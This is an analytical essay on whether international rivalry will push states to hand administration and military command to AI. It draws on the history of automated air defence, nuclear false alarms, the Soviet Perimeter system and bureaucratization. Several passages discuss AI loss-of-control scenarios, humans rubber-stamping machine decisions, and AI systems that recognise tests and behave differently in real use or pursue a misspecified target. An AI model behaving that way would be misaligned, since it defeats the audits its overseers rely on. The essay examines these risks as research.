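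His other main example is Igloo White, an American operation of 1967–72 against the supply route from North Vietnam through Laos. Aircraft dropped sensors disguised as twigs and jungle plants, which detected engine noise, body heat and the smell of urine. Computers in Thailand worked out where a convoy was heading, and the attacking jets' own computers steered them to the right square on the map. The central computers could also release the bombs, so a pilot might only watch. This went further than SAGE towards letting machines carry out an attack, and the whole process took about five minutes. The operation cost around $1 billion a year. The guerrillas learned to set off the sensors with tape recordings and bags of urine. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed over 35,000 trucks, but a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the number claimed for a single year greatly exceeded the number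 of trucks the embassy believed North Vietnam had.

Igloo White is strong evidence for Edwards's argument, because the automated system kept its reputation for years while an enemy was fooling it. SAGE's reputation was never tested this way, because no bombers came. Market competition would usually expose a machine that didn't work, but military rivalry can leave one untested for decades while its supporters decide what counts as success.

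Volmar accepts much of this criticism, though he says Edwards got some facts wrong, such as confusing SAGE as a whole with its computer. He doubts that the Air Force was a single actor that saw a threat and chose a response. He uses the "garbage-can model" from the sociology of organizations, in which problems and solutions arise separately and sometimes get attached to each other because both are present at the same time. Whirlwind fits this description well. But without the Soviet bomb, Forrester would probably have lost most of his funding, and Congress would hardly have funded hundreds of radars. Rivalry explains why there was so much money for air defence, and the fact that Whirlwind already existed and needed a sponsor helps to explain why so much of that money went into automation.

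SAGE became a model for other systems. Edwards counted about 25 other computerized command systems that the American military was building in the late 1950s and 1960s, and NATO countries adopted similar air defences. What the Soviets did is less clear. Edwards found only one source on their air defence, which suggested to him an extremely decentralized system, and Earnest dismissed reports of a Soviet SAGE as Air Force propaganda. But Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet computing, describes networks that the Soviet military built for air defence, missile defence and satellite tracking. His account is probably the better guide because it rests on much more Soviet evidence.

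### Half an hour's warning

A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic, but an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. A president who wanted to launch his land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroyed them had to do so within that time. Suppose sensors need three minutes to detect an attack, officers need five to assess it and reach the president, and missile crews need eight to receive an order and launch. If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes, the president has 14 minutes to decide. If they take 12, he would have to decide four minutes before officers could tell him about the attack.

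Edwards wrote that nuclear war would be too fast and too vast for people to decide anything, and that militaries therefore came to depend on plans programmed in advance. This is true of detection, which satellites, radars and computers had largely taken over by the 1970s. But people still judged whether an alarm was real, and in at least three cases their judgment mattered.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site.

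On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the bomber force showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 220, then none, then more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers again checked the sensors, and they had a further reason to doubt the warning because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The same thing happened three days later. Technicians traced both false alarms to a faulty chip worth 46 cents. The system tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

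In a well-known story, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 220 missiles, then 2,200. He was about to call the president when he learned it was a false alarm. Writers often date this to 1979, but that year's alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, so June 1980 fits better. The story depends on what Brzezinski told a colleague, Robert Gates, who published it in 1996.

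The third alarm came from a new Soviet satellite system, which reported just after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He explained later that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars eventually confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

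Newspapers have overstated Petrov's role by calling him the man who saved the world. He commanded no missiles, and we know his reasoning mostly from interviews he gave years later. Soviet leaders would also have sought radar confirmation before launching, at least if they followed their usual procedure. But relations were so bad that autumn that an officer who simply passed on what his screen showed could have done a great deal of harm.

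In all three cases, people rejected the alarm because they had information from outside the system that raised it, or at least a sense of what a real attack would look like. A program could have compared the display with the sensors in 1979 and 1980, but it is harder to imagine a program in 1983 judging whether anyone would start a war with five missiles.

False alarms were also common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that in 18 months NORAD had received 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way, or about 98 a year. If an automatic system authorised to retaliate had misjudged only one in 10,000 such alarms, the risk of accidental war would have been about 1 per cent a year, or roughly one in three over 40 years. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but it shows how reliable a machine would have to be before a government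 could sensibly let it make this decision.

People make such mistakes too. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air-defence commanders mistook a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory for a spy plane and ordered a fighter to shoot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The famous false alarms are also a biased sample, because they could be remembered as wars avoided only if people judged them correctly.

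Governments had other ways to deal with short warning. Missiles on submarines could survive a first strike, so a president who relied on them didn't have to decide within minutes. From 1961 to 1990 the United States kept a command plane in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if Washington and the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. Rivalry made quick decisions valuable, but it also made leaders fear accidental war, which gave them a reason to keep those decisions for themselves. Edwards quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who thought this fear did much to make American command so centralized from the 1950s on.

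### The Soviet "dead hand"

A Soviet system came closest to handing the final decision to a machine. By the early 1980s, leaders in Moscow feared that American missiles might kill them before they could give any order. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. These could reach their targets in about ten minutes, although the Americans said that Moscow was out of range.

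The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993. The fullest accounts are by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, and by the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) drew on Yarynich and other participants. They agree on the main points. The leadership or the General Staff first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Perimeter then checked whether nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet territory, using sensors for light, radiation and ground shaking, and whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country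 and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The command rockets certainly existed. In a test in November 1984, one transmitted an order in flight and a missile elsewhere in the Soviet Union launched in response. The system went into service early the next year. The United States had put radio transmitters on some of its missiles for the same purpose in the 1960s.

Perimeter apparently needed a human crew to fire, contrary to legend, though Soviet designers did consider making it fully automatic. In the early 1990s an American researcher, John Hines, interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon, and some of them spoke of an automatic trigger. One designer, Viktor Surikov, said he had helped develop such a trigger but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that the system as built had a crew. These are the recollections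 of a few men, and no government has released the documents that would settle the matter.

The crew's freedom to decide is also uncertain. They would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating a nuclear attack on their country. An officer in that position might well have treated the launch as the last item on a checklist, so the human approval that the system formally required could have been close to automatic.

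Yarynich defended Perimeter on the grounds that it made war less likely. A leader who believes that an attack will destroy his ability to respond is under pressure to launch as soon as a warning comes in. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether the warning is false. The system could serve this purpose while secret from the Americans, because it only had to reassure the Soviet leaders who knew about it. But Yarynich had helped to build Perimeter, and nobody knows whether a Soviet leader would have waited.

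### The computer network that the ministries stopped

Soviet planners, working mostly on paper, tried to set prices and production targets for an entire economy. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, the head of a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed to do much of this work with a national computer network, later known as OGAS (from the Russian for "all-state automated system"). Slava Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008) and Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) tell its history.

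Glushkov wanted a network with a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 more in other large cities, and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. Data on supplies, output and labour would go up through the network, and plans would come down. His first version also replaced cash with electronic payments, but the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave that part out as too controversial. Glushkov estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles over 15 years and bring in at least 100 billion. He warned the future prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, that it would be harder to build than the space and nuclear programmes put together.

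American officials took Soviet computing seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.) The belief was sincere but wrong, because the Soviet commitment was never all-out.

Cold War rivalry did little to advance a 1959 proposal by Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet army engineer, for the military to build a network of computer centres and let civilian planners use the spare capacity. Kitov sent the proposal to Khrushchev with sharp criticism of the Ministry of Defence. The ministry was then asked to review the proposal, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership. The military kept building its own networks and did not share them.

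Glushkov's opponents were civilians. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the government's economic data, objected that it already did the job and then spent years revising his plan. Some economists preferred to let factories respond to profits, a reform that needed no computers and that Kosygin tried in 1965. Factory managers were cautious because they routinely hid spare capacity to get easier targets from planners, and accurate data would have exposed them.

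The Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970, after news of an American computer network had revived interest in it. Brezhnev and Kosygin were absent. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, said that he had seen computers turn the lights and music on and off in a henhouse to make the hens lay more, and that the country should start with practical uses like that. Glushkov believed Garbuzov was really worried that the network would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration at the finance ministry's expense. The Politburo approved more computers but dropped the national network. Each ministry then built systems to suit itself, many of which couldn't exchange data with one another.

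The only source for the henhouse story is the man who lost the argument. OGAS also faced serious technical problems. Soviet computers and telephone lines were scarce and unreliable, and even a working network would have collected whatever figures the managers chose to enter. But Gerovitch and Peters both conclude that the main obstacle lay in the ministries. The history of military computing supports them, because the same country and industry built networks where a single powerful organization wanted one for its own use.

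The Soviet ministries resemble the provincial lords and office-owners who had resisted bureaucratization, since controlling information gives an official bargaining power. They were harder to overcome in one respect: Prussia's king could bypass the estates by sending commissaries, but Soviet leaders needed the ministries to carry out the reform that would weaken them.

The main administrative reform to come out of the Pentagon was a budgeting method introduced by Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. It compared the costs and benefits of whole programmes and relied heavily on computers for its calculations. In 1965 President Johnson, impressed by the method, ordered all federal agencies to adopt it. The civilian agencies never got it to work well, and the government stopped requiring it in 1971. Officials argued over the figures the computers produced, and no agency let the computers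 make its decisions.

### Who stood to lose

Forrester had to win over sceptical generals, but SAGE gave their service a bigger budget and took little authority away from them. Its computers mostly did work that no established group of officials was already doing, such as combining hundreds of radar reports within seconds. Glushkov's network would have done work that several powerful ministries regarded as their own. Cold War rivalry drove both projects, and both promised to make the state stronger. On this evidence, who gains and loses inside a government is at least as good a predictor of whether it will automate a task as the strength of the foreign threat.

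The decision to use nuclear weapons differs from both, because the leaders themselves had the most to lose from delegating it. They might lose control of a war or start one by accident. Pressure from abroad was strongest here, and it led both countries to automate detection and the transmission of orders. But both kept people in between to make the decision, and neither country suffered for doing so.

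It is harder to say whether rejecting OGAS hurt the Soviet Union. The country fell behind economically and broke up in 1991, but the United States had no national planning network either. The Cold War offers no clear case of a state that refused to automate a decision and lost ground to a rival that had automated it, which is the kind of case needed to support the automation forecast.

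## Who argues that rivalry will compel states to automate, and how does the argument run?

Writers who expect rivalry to compel automation have no such case from the Cold War to cite, so they argue from a general theory of competition and predictions about what AI will be able to do. Allan Dafoe, who wrote about electricity with Ding, developed the theory. Dan Hendrycks, Kulveit and their co-authors apply similar reasoning to AI.

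### Competition and the open door

Dafoe calls his theory military–economic adaptationism. Historians have a well-known saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

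He pictures this as several layers of selection. Taste and culture affect what a community builds at first. But every way of life needs resources, so it has to survive economic competition, and sooner or later a neighbour tests it in war. In his doctoral thesis he added the natural environment as an outer layer, because a society can compete successfully with its rivals and still live in a way that its environment cannot sustain.

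Dafoe means the theory to apply to whole societies over long periods. A historian who studies how engineers designed one machine will find people arguing about ideas and interests, and probably no war, while one who compares civilisations over thousands of years will find that their energy use and speed of transport keep rising. Dafoe thinks each can be right at their own scale, much as the wind explains ripples on the sea while the Moon explains the tides. But forecasts about AI usually concern the next few decades, and a theory of long-run change in whole societies is a poor guide to what one ministry will do in ten years.

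Dafoe partly closes this gap with the idea of "vicarious selection", which he borrows from a historian of technology. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes, and a government can likewise imagine losing a war and reform beforehand. Competition can then change states quickly and without fighting, but only through what governments believe, which can be wrong. The US Air Force, for example, believed for years that Igloo White was destroying trucks in huge numbers.

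Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He says the shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This is an exaggeration, since Japanese lords kept matchlock guns throughout the period, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags for the Japanese to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop. About 15 years of upheaval led to the Meiji government and its reforms.

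The case shows that a country can't ignore military technology forever, but Japan managed to for more than two centuries. It kept its independence when outside pressure came and caught up within a few decades. Being an island helped, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out.

Dafoe's other example, Britain's electricity supply, is weaker. He says local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive. But Parliament had already legislated for a national grid in 1926, so the price of electricity probably mattered more than military danger. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still helps reformers at home.

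### Competing states and competing machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, tells a story he labels hypothetical and speculative about how people might hand over control to AI systems. Organizations first give the systems routine work and check the results carefully. After months or years without a correction, managers drop the checks to save time. They then set vaguer goals and give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks names economic or national competition as the driving force, because companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

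People plausibly stop checking a system when their checks find no errors, but stopping can be a bad mistake. Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a week and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while a clerk checks 20 a week at random. After 50 weeks she has checked 1,000 decisions. There is a 37 per cent chance that she has found no errors, although the system has made about 500. An office with a tight budget could then drop the checks, even without a foreign rival.

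In Hendrycks's paper, natural selection acts on AI systems rather than on states. Developers copy the systems that do well and abandon the rest, and he expects new generations to arrive much faster than human ones. His argument avoids a serious problem with selection among states, which disappear far too rarely to spread anything quickly. But it mainly explains which systems will be available to governments. Explaining why a government would give any of them authority still requires showing how governments respond to their rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the claim that strong pressures lead people to cede control and reduce oversight, but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and so adds little independent support.

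Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) deal with states more directly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Like Waltz, the three start from a world without a central authority, in which states try to preserve their relative power. They expect governments to come to rely on automated defence because a force without it would be outmatched. In their account, people automate through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions to save time or money, and gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back, without anyone seizing power.

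Kulveit and colleagues add two reasons for automating that are unrelated to foreign rivalry. AI could run an administration more cheaply and consistently than officials do. It could also make the government's hold on power more secure, because machines, if the government really controls them, don't take bribes or build independent power bases. A state facing no foreign threat might automate for these reasons, so automation alone wouldn't confirm the forecast that rivalry will compel states to automate. To support their claim that states relying on people may fall behind, they cite earlier writing on AI and strategy but give no actual case.

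Some newer work warns about competition for a different reason. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk, defined as a race in which developers or state-like actors become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. People can worry about such a race without worrying that officials will lose authority, because a government could rush out a bad system while its officials keep all their powers.

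### The argument as premises

These authors mostly argue through scenarios and general claims. Put together, their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. A state that hands a task to AI gains a decisive advantage over a state that leaves the task to people.
2. Rival states can see the advantage and what produced it.
3. They are able to adopt AI for the same task.
4. A state that refuses suffers serious harm before it can revise its choice.
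5. No agreement, ally or alternative defence removes the pressure.

Therefore, rivalry will compel states to move administration and command from people to AI.

The work of Hintze, Tilly and Waltz can't establish that AI gives a decisive advantage. Hintze and Tilly explained why soldiers and taxes mattered in the wars that European rulers fought. Waltz expected states to copy whatever works, which leaves open what works. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, even extra revenue gives a threatened ruler a reason to reform only if money has enough influence on who wins wars. A forecaster has to show that AI has a similar influence, task by task, because faster tax assessments, for example, may save a lot of money without changing the result of any war.

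Waltz gives some support to the claim that rivals will notice. Other states could see that Prussia had beaten France, and foreign officers could visit the Prussian staff college. But software is easier to hide, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a quick victory came from AI, better missiles or a badly led enemy. Governments might then copy the wrong thing, or a system that has never worked.

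Waltz said little about whether states can adopt the practices they see elsewhere, and later research is mixed. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. A government can rent an AI model far more easily than it can build an aircraft carrier, but it may still lack the engineers and records to use the model well. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates this problem with tanks, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany adopted more systematically and used more effectively in the Second.

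Tilly and Waltz both held that states which neglect their strength suffer for it, but such states may still have time to change course. Japan did, and so did the seven South American armies that took decades to bring in full foreign missions. For rivalry to compel states to automate, AI would have to be unusual in leaving them too little time to catch up. Some of these authors think it is, though their claims don't follow from the history of state formation. Kulveit and colleagues point to first-mover advantages in military uses, economic planning and diplomacy. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI systems which do AI research could let the leading state stay ahead for years or even indefinitely.

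Anarchy helps to explain why states can't end the competition simply by relying on one another's promises. But Waltz also expected threatened states to look for allies, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion even if its bureaucracy is slow. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and nobody could verify that they had given those capabilities up. Yet they also describe how a state that falls behind can threaten to sabotage its rival's most dangerous AI projects, by hacking or even by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If such threats work, a state may be able to protect itself without matching its rival.

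### Using AI without giving up authority

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. "Handing a task to AI" can mean that a machine advises an official, acts once he approves, or acts on its own. If the advantage comes from good advice, rivalry will push states to take advice from machines. Suppose Osk's army supplies its troops better because a program predicts which bridges will fail and engineers use the predictions to decide what to repair. That gives Marn a reason to get a similar program, but not to dismiss its engineers.

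The argument also needs the premise that keeping humans in authority hurts a state's ability to compete more than it helps. Testing this premise requires comparing two states with equally good AI, only one of which keeps people in charge. Showing that a state with AI beats a state without it isn't enough.

The harm done by waiting for a human decision varies greatly between tasks. A 30-second human check is useless if a missile will hit the ship in 20 seconds, but a 30-second delay makes no difference to a decision about next year's budget. This suggests that the pressure to automate would be strong for a few fast military tasks and much weaker for most of what governments do.

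The usual reply is that human approval becomes nominal even where the law still requires it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the human in the loop may reflexively click "accept, accept, accept". Suppose a system sends an officer 600 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift. If he studies each for five minutes, he gets through only 120 and slows his army down, while a rival that doesn't require human approval can act on all 600. If he tries to keep up, he has one minute for each and probably relies on the machine's judgment, in which case his approval means little.

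This is a good argument against expecting people to approve every case. But people can use their authority in other ways, such as by deciding which kinds of target the system may attack, where and for how long. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend something close to this. They think human approval of every small engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks, partly because of the danger of a "flash war", in which a small error by a machine leads to destructive reprisals before anyone can step in. The American and Soviet governments kept people in the decision to use nuclear weapons partly out of a similar fear. So although Hendrycks and colleagues describe how armed forces might cede authority, they also think a competitive state can and should keep the most important part of it.

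Kulveit and colleagues give a more difficult version of the reply. They imagine politicians who still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. No government decides to give up its authority in this scenario, and officials would still sign everything they signed before. To tell whether they still have any real say, we would need to know how often they reject the AI's proposals, whether they have independent information for doing so and what happens to their careers afterwards.

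It is also unclear who would lose authority to whom. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI can strengthen one party's control at another's expense, such as a government's at the expense of its people, but several parties can lose control at once. A president whose orders go to obedient machines might have more power than one who has to persuade generals. In this case, officials would lose authority mainly to the president.

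The same work gives a competitive reason to keep people. It cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' paid use of large language models through programming interfaces. One fault in a widely used model could therefore disrupt many organizations at once. If governments depended on so few suppliers, a state that had kept trained officials could keep working through a failure that stopped its more automated rivals. But this advantage would be invisible until the failure happened, and finance ministries tend to cut things whose value they can't see.

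### A realist case for holding back

People who argue from rivalry usually treat a state's wish to survive as a reason to automate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same wish to argue for restraint. They discuss the proposal that the United States should race China to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

They adopt the racers' assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Its abilities would have to grow too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their security, a view international relations scholars call defensive realism.

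Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. If the rival can steal the technology instead, winning the race brings little advantage. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden progress that would make it decisive would leave them little time to learn to control it. The few people controlling it could also overthrow their own government.

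Many writers describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes this view of AI development and cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. His working paper is preliminary, and two armies already fighting each other are a poor guide to rivals at peace. Katzke and Futerman think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

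| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table fits their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then with these numbers holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so a state would need little trust in its rival. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

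In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. Restraint would be safer only if the Americans were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

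The example leaves out the danger of war, which is central to the paper's case. If building also carried, say, a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer even without more trust. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely leaders think war and loss of control are. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. If leaders value winning above mutual restraint, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma after all, and no amount of trust will stop the race. Brooks's distinction also matters, because a treaty that is 90 per cent reliable won't much reassure a government that plans for the worst possible case.

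Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They admit that verification could become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed far less computing power.

They don't extend this optimism to AI in general. Arms inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning so much that they endanger the country they inspect, which is very hard when the same AI models serve hospitals, tax offices and armies. An agreement to keep people in charge of ordinary administration or command would probably fail for this reason. Satellites also can't show whether an officer reads a proposal before approving it.

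But Katzke and Futerman also say that if AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, rivals can probably keep up and no state gains a decisive advantage. This is a problem for the automation forecast because a state that waits then loses less and has time to catch up, even though an agreement to limit AI is harder to reach. The prospect of a sudden and overwhelming advantage also weakens the forecast, because it gives states strong reasons to agree on limits or sabotage one another's projects. Rivalry is most likely to compel automation between these extremes, where falling behind does serious harm but no single step is alarming enough to provoke a treaty or an attack.

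## Is bureaucratization a good analogue for automation by AI?

No state has yet moved most of its administration or command to AI, so any precedent has to come from an older change. Bureaucratization is the obvious candidate, because AI might replace the officials who once replaced nobles and tax contractors. The right-hand column of the table describes only what AI might do.

| | Bureaucratization | Automation by AI |
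|---|---|---|
| **What rulers gain** | More revenue, uniform rules, agents they can dismiss | Faster and cheaper decisions, uniform rules, agents that want no salary or title |
| **What they delegate** | Mostly routine decisions under written rules | Routine decisions, and possibly judgment as well |
| **To whom** | Thousands of trained subjects with careers and families | A few systems, which a private or foreign firm may have built |
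| **How they check it** | Superiors, files, surprise inspections, transfers | Logs, test cases, audits, other AI systems |
| **How long it takes** | About 70 years in Prussia and 80 for England's customs and excise | Unknown |
| **Whether they can reverse it** | Yes, while nobles or contractors can still do the work | Yes, while trained officials remain |

### A machine made of people

Weber compared bureaucracy with machinery in an essay extracted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, part of an anthology about the state. He wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy has the same kind of advantage over other forms of organization as machine production has over production without machines. It works faster and more precisely, keeps better files, and has more obedient officials. He considered this technical superiority the decisive reason bureaucracy spread. A local notable who governed in his spare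 time was slower and harder to command, and even if he took no salary, his delays could cost the public a good deal of money.

Kulveit and colleagues claim similar advantages for AI, which can also work around the clock and put new regulations into force almost immediately. Bureaucratization and automation can also both help rulers bypass people they don't trust. Weber mentions that Persia's telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah rather than through the local authorities. A government could similarly use AI to watch its own officials.

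Rivalry between states was only part of Weber's explanation of bureaucratization. He thought standing armies and the need to fund them had promoted bureaucracy in most cases, but that in his own time the demand for quick, predictable administration came mainly from the market economy. He also observed that bureaucracy advanced most slowly where older arrangements already worked well, as government by notables did in England. If the same is true of AI, states with competent civil services may face less pressure to automate, although their good records would make automation easier.

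Even Weber saw limits to comparing bureaucracy with a machine. He described people's anger at the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in legal papers and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. A human official can notice that a rule has produced an absurd result, and some will do something about it.

Weber thought an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy, because its officials share an interest in keeping it going, the public can't do their work, and chaos follows if they stop. But he also thought it was easy to take over, since an occupying army has to change only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned in 1890, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on calmly without him.

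AI would probably be hard to remove too, because the officials who could replace it will have retired or found other jobs. Unlike a bureaucracy, though, it would not resist removal to protect its own interests, at least if it has no aims of its own. It might be even easier to take over than a bureaucracy. If a usurper inherits 50,000 officials, some will delay, leak or resign, whereas a few obedient AI systems may offer no such resistance.

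### Three ways to tax beer

Suppose the king of Osk wants to tax beer but doesn't know how much his brewers sell. He could sell a contractor the right to collect the tax, hire salaried collectors or, in a modern Osk, leave the work to an AI system.

The contractor keeps what he collects, so he has good reason to look for hidden barrels. *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) explains that an auction also helps the king learn what the tax is worth. If three contractors could clear £120,000, £110,000 and £95,000 after their costs, the bidding stops when the second drops out, and the king gets about £110,000 even if he knows nothing about the beer trade. Elizabeth I earned more from her customs contractors than she ever had from direct collection.

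But a contractor may take so much from brewers that they close, because his lease will soon end. He also gains power over a king who borrows from him. After 1600 the English and French crowns increasingly wanted advances on future taxes, and small groups of financiers who could lend large sums replaced competing bidders. Charles I borrowed against customs revenue several years in advance. Kings were also unreliable partners, and in France only a third of the leases between 1598 and 1655 ran their full term.

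Johnson and Koyama argue that because this arrangement had no auction to find the cheapest collector, it gave the crown more reason to simplify its taxes and standardize weights and measures. In their account, those changes also made it easier for ordinary employees to take over the collecting. England, the more uniform country, took over its customs in 1671 and its excise in 1683. According to *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005), the English change moved profits from contractors and monopolists to the treasury. France kept its contractors until the Revolution. White's *From privatized to government-administered tax collection* (2005) attributes this to the difficulty of monitoring employees and of borrowing cheaply. The change could also be reversed. Parliament took the customs away from the contractors in 1641, but the restored monarchy gave them back to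 the survivors in 1660.

A salary removes a collector's incentive to overcharge brewers, but also his incentive to look for hidden barrels. Thomas Paine was an excise officer when he wrote *Case of the Excise Officers* in 1772. A mounted officer nominally earned £50 a year but had about £32 left after tax, charges and the cost of his horse. The excise posted him far from his relatives, so when he needed help, the nearest people were the traders he inspected. Some officers colluded with the traders, and others were afraid to offend them by looking into an unregistered room. Paine knew of one trader who had cost the revenue over £160 a year, while the officer got a trifle in return. Paine was asking Parliament for higher pay, so he had a motive to emphasize such cases. But he knew the subject well, having once lost his own post for recording inspections he had not made.

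The AI system doesn't need to travel by horse or take bribes. It might estimate each brewery's output from grain purchases and electricity use, then send a bill. It could fail by pursuing the target its designers set instead of what they wanted. If the target is revenue per hour of work, it may bill small brewers who can't afford to appeal but not large ones with lawyers. It might also follow instructions from a hacker or from the firm that built it. Inspectors can test it on accounts for which they already know the correct bill, but Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often tell a test from real use, so a system that passes may still behave badly when it is used on real accounts.

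Officials mostly fail separately, whereas a single system can fail everywhere at once. Suppose Osk has 1,000 collectors, and each has a 5 per cent chance each year of turning corrupt and losing the king £100,000. He loses about £5 million a year and hardly ever more than £7 million. If one system does all the work and has a 5 per cent chance each year of failing in every district at once, the average loss is the same, but he loses £100 million in about one year in twenty. He might not survive such a loss during a war.

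Disobedience isn't always a failure. A collector might refuse to seize the tools of a brewer whose house has just burned down, and so might a contractor who hopes to tax the brewer next year. Designers could allow an AI system to make such exceptions, but they would have to think of them beforehand or trust the system to recognize them.

### When rulers needed more people

Bureaucracies and mass armies replaced a few powerful intermediaries with many ordinary people. By 1783 Britain had more customs and excise collectors than Anglican clergymen, according to *alcohol and the fiscal military state*, a set of University of Warwick lecture slides. AI would do the opposite, because a government could do more with fewer employees.

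Kulveit and colleagues think this difference matters a great deal because, as Tilly argued, rulers conceded rights to people whose money and service they needed. Governments also had to avoid badly mistreating the population their soldiers and police came from, and had to rely on soldiers and police who could refuse orders. If AI supplied the revenue and the force, all these restraints would weaken.

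Their example of schooling is less clear than they suggest. They say that states invested in schools to get educated workers and motivated soldiers. But Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 article they cite on this point, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. These governments acted more from fear of their people than from a need for their skills. This still supports the worry about AI, since a government with better surveillance would have less to fear from its people and so less reason to educate them.

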